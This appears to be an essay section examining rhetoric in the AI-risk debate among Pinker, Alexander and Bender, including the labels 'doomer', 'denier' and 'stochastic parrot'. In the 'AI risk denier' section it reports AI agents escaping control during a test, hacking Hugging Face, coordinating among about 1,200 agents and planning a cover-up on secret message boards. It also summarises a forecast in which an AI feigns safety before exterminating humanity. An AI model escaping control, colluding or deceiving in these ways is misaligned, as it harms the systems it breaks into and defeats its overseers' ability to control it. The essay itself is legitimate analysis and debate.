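In one respect, the evidence about causes is better for AI than for people. Psychologists can't enlarge someone's brain to see which scores go up, but developers can train a larger model on more data, and Alexander says that a wide range of abilities has improved together when they have done so. This supports a common cause, the scale of the training. But developers also change other things between generations, so comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Scale is also a fact about how people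 built a model, not a quantity of intelligence inside it.

The factor therefore shows only that scores are predictable. Alexander says he does not need more. His argument requires only that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way" and that later models will keep improving until they pass humans. The last step is a forecast. Alexander argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point, but it could still stop at a point nobody predicted. In one place he calls continued improvement the "default hypothesis", which is fair. In another he makes the kind of slip that critics of his side look for, and says without qualification that machine intelligence "will exceed human intelligence".

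### Super-sized machines

Alexander's most effective argument against Pinker comes from a 2017 spoof paper on the impossibility of super-sized machines, in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In Alexander's retelling, the argument is that calling any machine "bigger" than a person is unsophisticated, because size is not a single quantity that people can extrapolate from microbes to short humans to tall humans to elephants. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches high. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, and Alexander concludes that words can be vague at the margins and still be perfectly usable in extreme cases.

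The joke works because a cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, weight and volume, so every way of combining these measurements ranks the ship as larger. When each side is ahead on some measurements, the ranking depends on how much each one counts. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at plumbing, and a person scores 50 at both. If the two skills count equally, the machine scores 55 overall and the person 50. If plumbing counts for 70 percent, the machine scores 41 and the person still scores 50.

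Alexander is right that GPT-6 compared with GPT-2 resembles the ship. A present-day AI compared with a person resembles the plumbing example, as he admits. He expects this difficulty to disappear if AI keeps improving, because even its weakest skills should eventually pass the human level. That could happen even if intelligence has many dimensions, so Pinker can't use those dimensions to show that superintelligence is impossible.

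The joke does not refute Pinker's other point. A machine that beat people at every test would still have to learn about the world by observing it and running experiments, some of which take years however clever the experimenter is. This is a reason to doubt the fastest and most dramatic scenarios, but less of a reason to doubt the danger altogether, since a system could be dangerous without being omniscient if it knew enough more than the people trying to stop it.

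Alexander also accused Pinker of having doubted, at every stage, that the models would get much better. What Pinker wrote in 2022 mostly supports this. Asked whether larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought such systems lacked a model of the world and that enormous training sets could at best compensate for this. He was wrong, though he had hedged his prediction. He also said that even if the blunders disappeared, it would not show that the models were approaching artificial general intelligence. He may be right, but in that case the blunders were never strong evidence that the models weren't approaching it.

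*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* is more even-handed. It rejects the idea of ranking all minds on a single scale, so it does not treat a silly mistake on an easy task as proof that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, or an excellent IQ test score as proof that it has broad abilities.

### Did Pinker attack ideas or people?

In his September letter, Pinker also defended his vocabulary. He stood by his claim that most of the "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips. He added that people should not confuse attacking an idea with attacking a person.

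Pinker's use of "doomer" mostly fits this distinction. In "doomer scenario", the label describes a story, and he could say "scenario in which AI kills everyone" without changing his meaning. "Doomerism", in the letter's subtitle, is a little worse because it makes a forecast sound like a creed, though Pinker may not have chosen it, since editors often write subtitles.

But the distinction covers only what Pinker said about ideas. Alexander accused him of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI because they are male and that they can't be trusted because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker wrote that the accusation puzzled him. If he did spread such claims, they were attacks on people, because a forecaster's sex or lifestyle has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. Alexander also went beyond ideas when he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable",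 although he promised to answer the arguments before questioning anyone's honor.

Pinker replied at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opened with one of the endings of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI pretends to be safe, brings peace and cures for most diseases, and then exterminates humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker noted that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median estimates were somewhat later. He also compared Alexander's estimates of extinction risk, between one in five and one in three, with the betting odds on a candidate for the presidential nomination.

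*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and "not an elixir". Alexander had already denied that intelligence was a mysterious fluid, so the two men disagree less on this question than they seem to. The objection applies better to someone who treats intelligence as a substance and concludes that a machine with more of it must be able to do anything.

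Robbins also quotes Pinker's description of estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". This objection doesn't favor either side, because if estimates of extinction risk are only moods, then low estimates are too, and "preposterous" amounts to an estimate close to zero. Pinker could argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something unprecedented. That is a reasonable rule for choosing a starting estimate, but anyone who follows it still has to defend an estimate. The comparison with betting odds was better because it treated the number as a claim about the world.

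### "Artificial intelligence" and the exempt parrot

Bender directs the charge at the name of the whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article dated January 2026, she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, it began as marketing. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for a 1956 summer project that ranged from programming languages to artificial neurons, and they wanted to distance it from the rival field of cybernetics. People now use the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender thinks the shared name makes these separate systems, each built for a purpose, look like a single thing that can learn to do anything.

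She is right about the proteins and the photographs, and laws and news stories about "AI" are often unclear for this reason. Her argument is weaker for LLMs, since one model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. She is also more consistent than Pinker in one way, because she cites Gould to reject the idea that a single number can represent a person's abilities, so she doesn't have to explain why humans would be an exception.

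Bender extends the criticism to metaphors. She warns that people have compared the brain to a computer so often that the public may take the comparison for "simply a truth of the world". Her warning describes reification well. The same worry could apply to "stochastic parrot", which journalists now repeat as a plain fact but, as she explained that May, she considers a description or a metaphor that no experiment can refute.

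There are good arguments for Bender's treating the two terms differently. "Stochastic parrot" is obviously a metaphor, whereas "artificial intelligence" sounds like a literal name. "Stochastic parrot" also describes one kind of technology, while "artificial intelligence" covers many. And companies use the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money, which they don't do with "stochastic parrot". Bender cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached 252.3 billion dollars in 2024. If a misleading name does more damage when powerful people use it, critics can reasonably spend more time on "artificial intelligence" than on a phrase that four researchers coined to object to it.

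This justifies paying more attention to one name than the other, but not judging them by different rules. Bender's article makes the exemption hard to maintain. She describes "stochastic parrot" as a "recharacterization" of OpenAI's chatbot that "undermines" Sam Altman's claim to be creating artificial intelligence. A metaphor can undermine a claim only if it is accurate in the relevant respect, so it is fair to ask whether this one is. In a footnote about supposed reasoning abilities, she proposes the "alternative hypothesis" that the system models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly produces likely next words, which people misinterpret as reasoning. This hypothesis is very close to the popular meaning of "stochastic parrot". She could avoid the inconsistency by exempting only the image of the parrot and leaving the hypothesis open to refutation.

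Bender has another explanation for the criticism. In an exchange reproduced in *on flocks*, she told Eryk Salvaggio that the phrase's notoriety was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio agreed, and said that of all the metaphors for LLMs, the one that attracts sustained abuse came from a group of women. This may well account for some of the abuse, and for why "neural network", which is also a biological metaphor, attracts so little. But a critic with bad motives can still be right about a sentence, and by Bloor's rule, anyone who explains hostility to the phrase by its social causes should be willing to look for social causes of its popularity too.

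Bender has also been labelled. Prospect quotes her lament about "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI, and complains that journalists believe anyone from the industry but put critical voices in a "sceptics box". In the same passage, Prospect puts people in the industry in boxes too, as "boosters or doomers".

### "AI risk denier"

People who fear AI have their own label for opponents, "AI risk deniers". It appears in the title of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which The Nation published in September 2026. One of Ruby's readers had predicted that critics would answer complaints about "doomer" by pointing to this phrase.

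"Denier" is about as bad as "doomer", both in what it presupposes and in how permanent it makes a person's view sound. People usually apply it to those who reject established facts about the Holocaust or climate change, so "AI risk denier" implies that the risk is established too and that only stubbornness could explain the doubt. Because it is a noun for a person, it also makes the doubt sound permanent.

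How unfair the label "denier" is depends on which risk the person denies. Futrelle mostly cites things that have already happened. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on secret message boards. Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own agents. Someone who still insists that AI agents can't escape control and break into computers is denying a fact, so "denier" would be harsh but accurate.

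A reader can accept every detail of the hacking and still doubt the warnings about takeover and extinction, which are judgments by well-informed people. Futrelle quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Pinker's letter ran under a subtitle that called the dangers of AI "real", and Robbins notes that he and Alexander agree that the machine is dangerous and needs regulation. A label that groups Pinker with people who think AI is harmless obscures what he is disputing.

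Calling Ruby a hypocrite because of a headline in The Nation would be unfair. Ruby did not write it, and Futrelle may not have either. Sharing a fear of AI does not make people responsible for one another's vocabulary. But someone who has complained about "doomer" and then hears a friend say "denier" can easily show, by objecting, that the complaint was about labels and not just about which side was being labeled.

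### Critics of their own side

Some people do criticize their own side's language. Alex Turner criticized his own field's use of "reward" and "power-seeking", including his own past mistakes. Among the skeptics, Salvaggio said in 2026 that he was "stepping back" from the parrot metaphor for agentic systems.

His reasons were partly tactical. He had defended the phrase to a room of AI designers in San Francisco and realized that many people stop listening as soon as they hear it. Margaret Mitchell's post limiting the phrase to LLMs also made him wonder whether any bird metaphor suited larger systems. But he still thinks the description is right, with one quibble about whether LLMs really work "without any reference to meaning". Dropping the phrase for these reasons does not amount to admitting that it misled anyone.

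Salvaggio came closer to self-criticism when he discussed people who use the parrot idea carelessly. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans had complained that, because of this idea, much of the intellectual left considers fundamental questions about AI's abilities "settled". Salvaggio replied that this does not describe serious scholarship, whose objections concern labor, accountability and waste and would stand even if the systems worked perfectly. But he conceded that the caricature "is not from nowhere", because a good deal of lazy criticism depends on everyone discovering that AI is useless. He added that this puts off people who find the tools useful and might otherwise listen to the other criticisms.

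Bender wrote that she had stopped reading Salvaggio's essay on "flocks" after its first sentence, "AI technology is advancing", though she later came back to ask which systems he meant by "AI" and how he was measuring "advancing". Salvaggio replied that his next sentence specified large language models, and pointed out that Bender co-wrote a paper whose title refers to "the advancement of large language models". Her objection looks like an isolated demand for rigor, though not a clear one. Salvaggio himself allowed that she may have changed her mind since or been outvoted on the title, and the title does name a specific technology. The quarrel is also an example of people policing words within their own side, which they sometimes do more severely than across sides.

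Criticizing an ally is good evidence of sincerity, but its absence proves little, because many people write about AI only once or twice and never have occasion to correct a friend. A writer may also concede something trivial about their own side to look fair before attacking the other. The criticism is therefore convincing only when it concedes something important, as Turner's did when he argued that colleagues had based a good part of the case for AI risk on misleading words.

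### What "you do it too" can show

When a critic says that "sharp left turn" reifies a guess, a natural reply is that the critic says "stochastic parrot". This reply is a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which is a fallacy when people offer it as a defense. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that both sides have made the same mistake. A critic who regularly makes that mistake can still be right that Soares once wrote about a conjecture as though it were a fact, because that depends on what Soares wrote.

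A critic who objects to reification only in opponents may not believe in the standard, so readers have less reason to trust that critic's judgment about which names deserve the charge. But if the critic supports the charge with quotations and an argument, readers can check those themselves, and the critic's character hardly matters.

A better argument sounds similar but challenges the standard instead of accusing the critic of reification too. Alexander argued that if "it isn't a single quantity" were enough to discredit a concept, it would also discredit size and human intelligence, both of which Pinker accepts, so the standard must be too strict. This is a legitimate way to refute a general rule. It can't show that machine intelligence is a good concept, because a concept can be bad even if one objection to it fails. Alexander needed his evidence about test scores to show that, and that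 evidence has to be sound on its own.

By the same reasoning, Bender's inconsistency is a reason for her to apply her warning about metaphors to "stochastic parrot", but it is no reason to think that "artificial intelligence" names one coherent technology.

### How common is the double standard?

A handful of disputes can't show whether the charge is applied evenly. Pinker, Alexander and Bender are prominent, write a great deal and argue in public, so their inconsistencies are easy to find. People who apply the charge evenly, or quietly drop a word after a friend objects to it, leave much less evidence. Someone trying to embarrass either side could collect more examples in an afternoon, but a longer list wouldn't show how common the inconsistency is.

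A proper study would begin with a random sample of passages in which each side uses its favorite names. Readers would judge whether each passage treats a guess as settled, and researchers would then check which passages drew complaints and from whom. If skeptics treated a guess as settled in 20 percent of passages and people who fear AI did so in 30 percent, researchers would need roughly 290 passages from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to compare how readily critics complain when each side makes the same mistake, since only passages with the mistake would count. The readers would have to come from both camps, because the names reveal which side wrote a passage.
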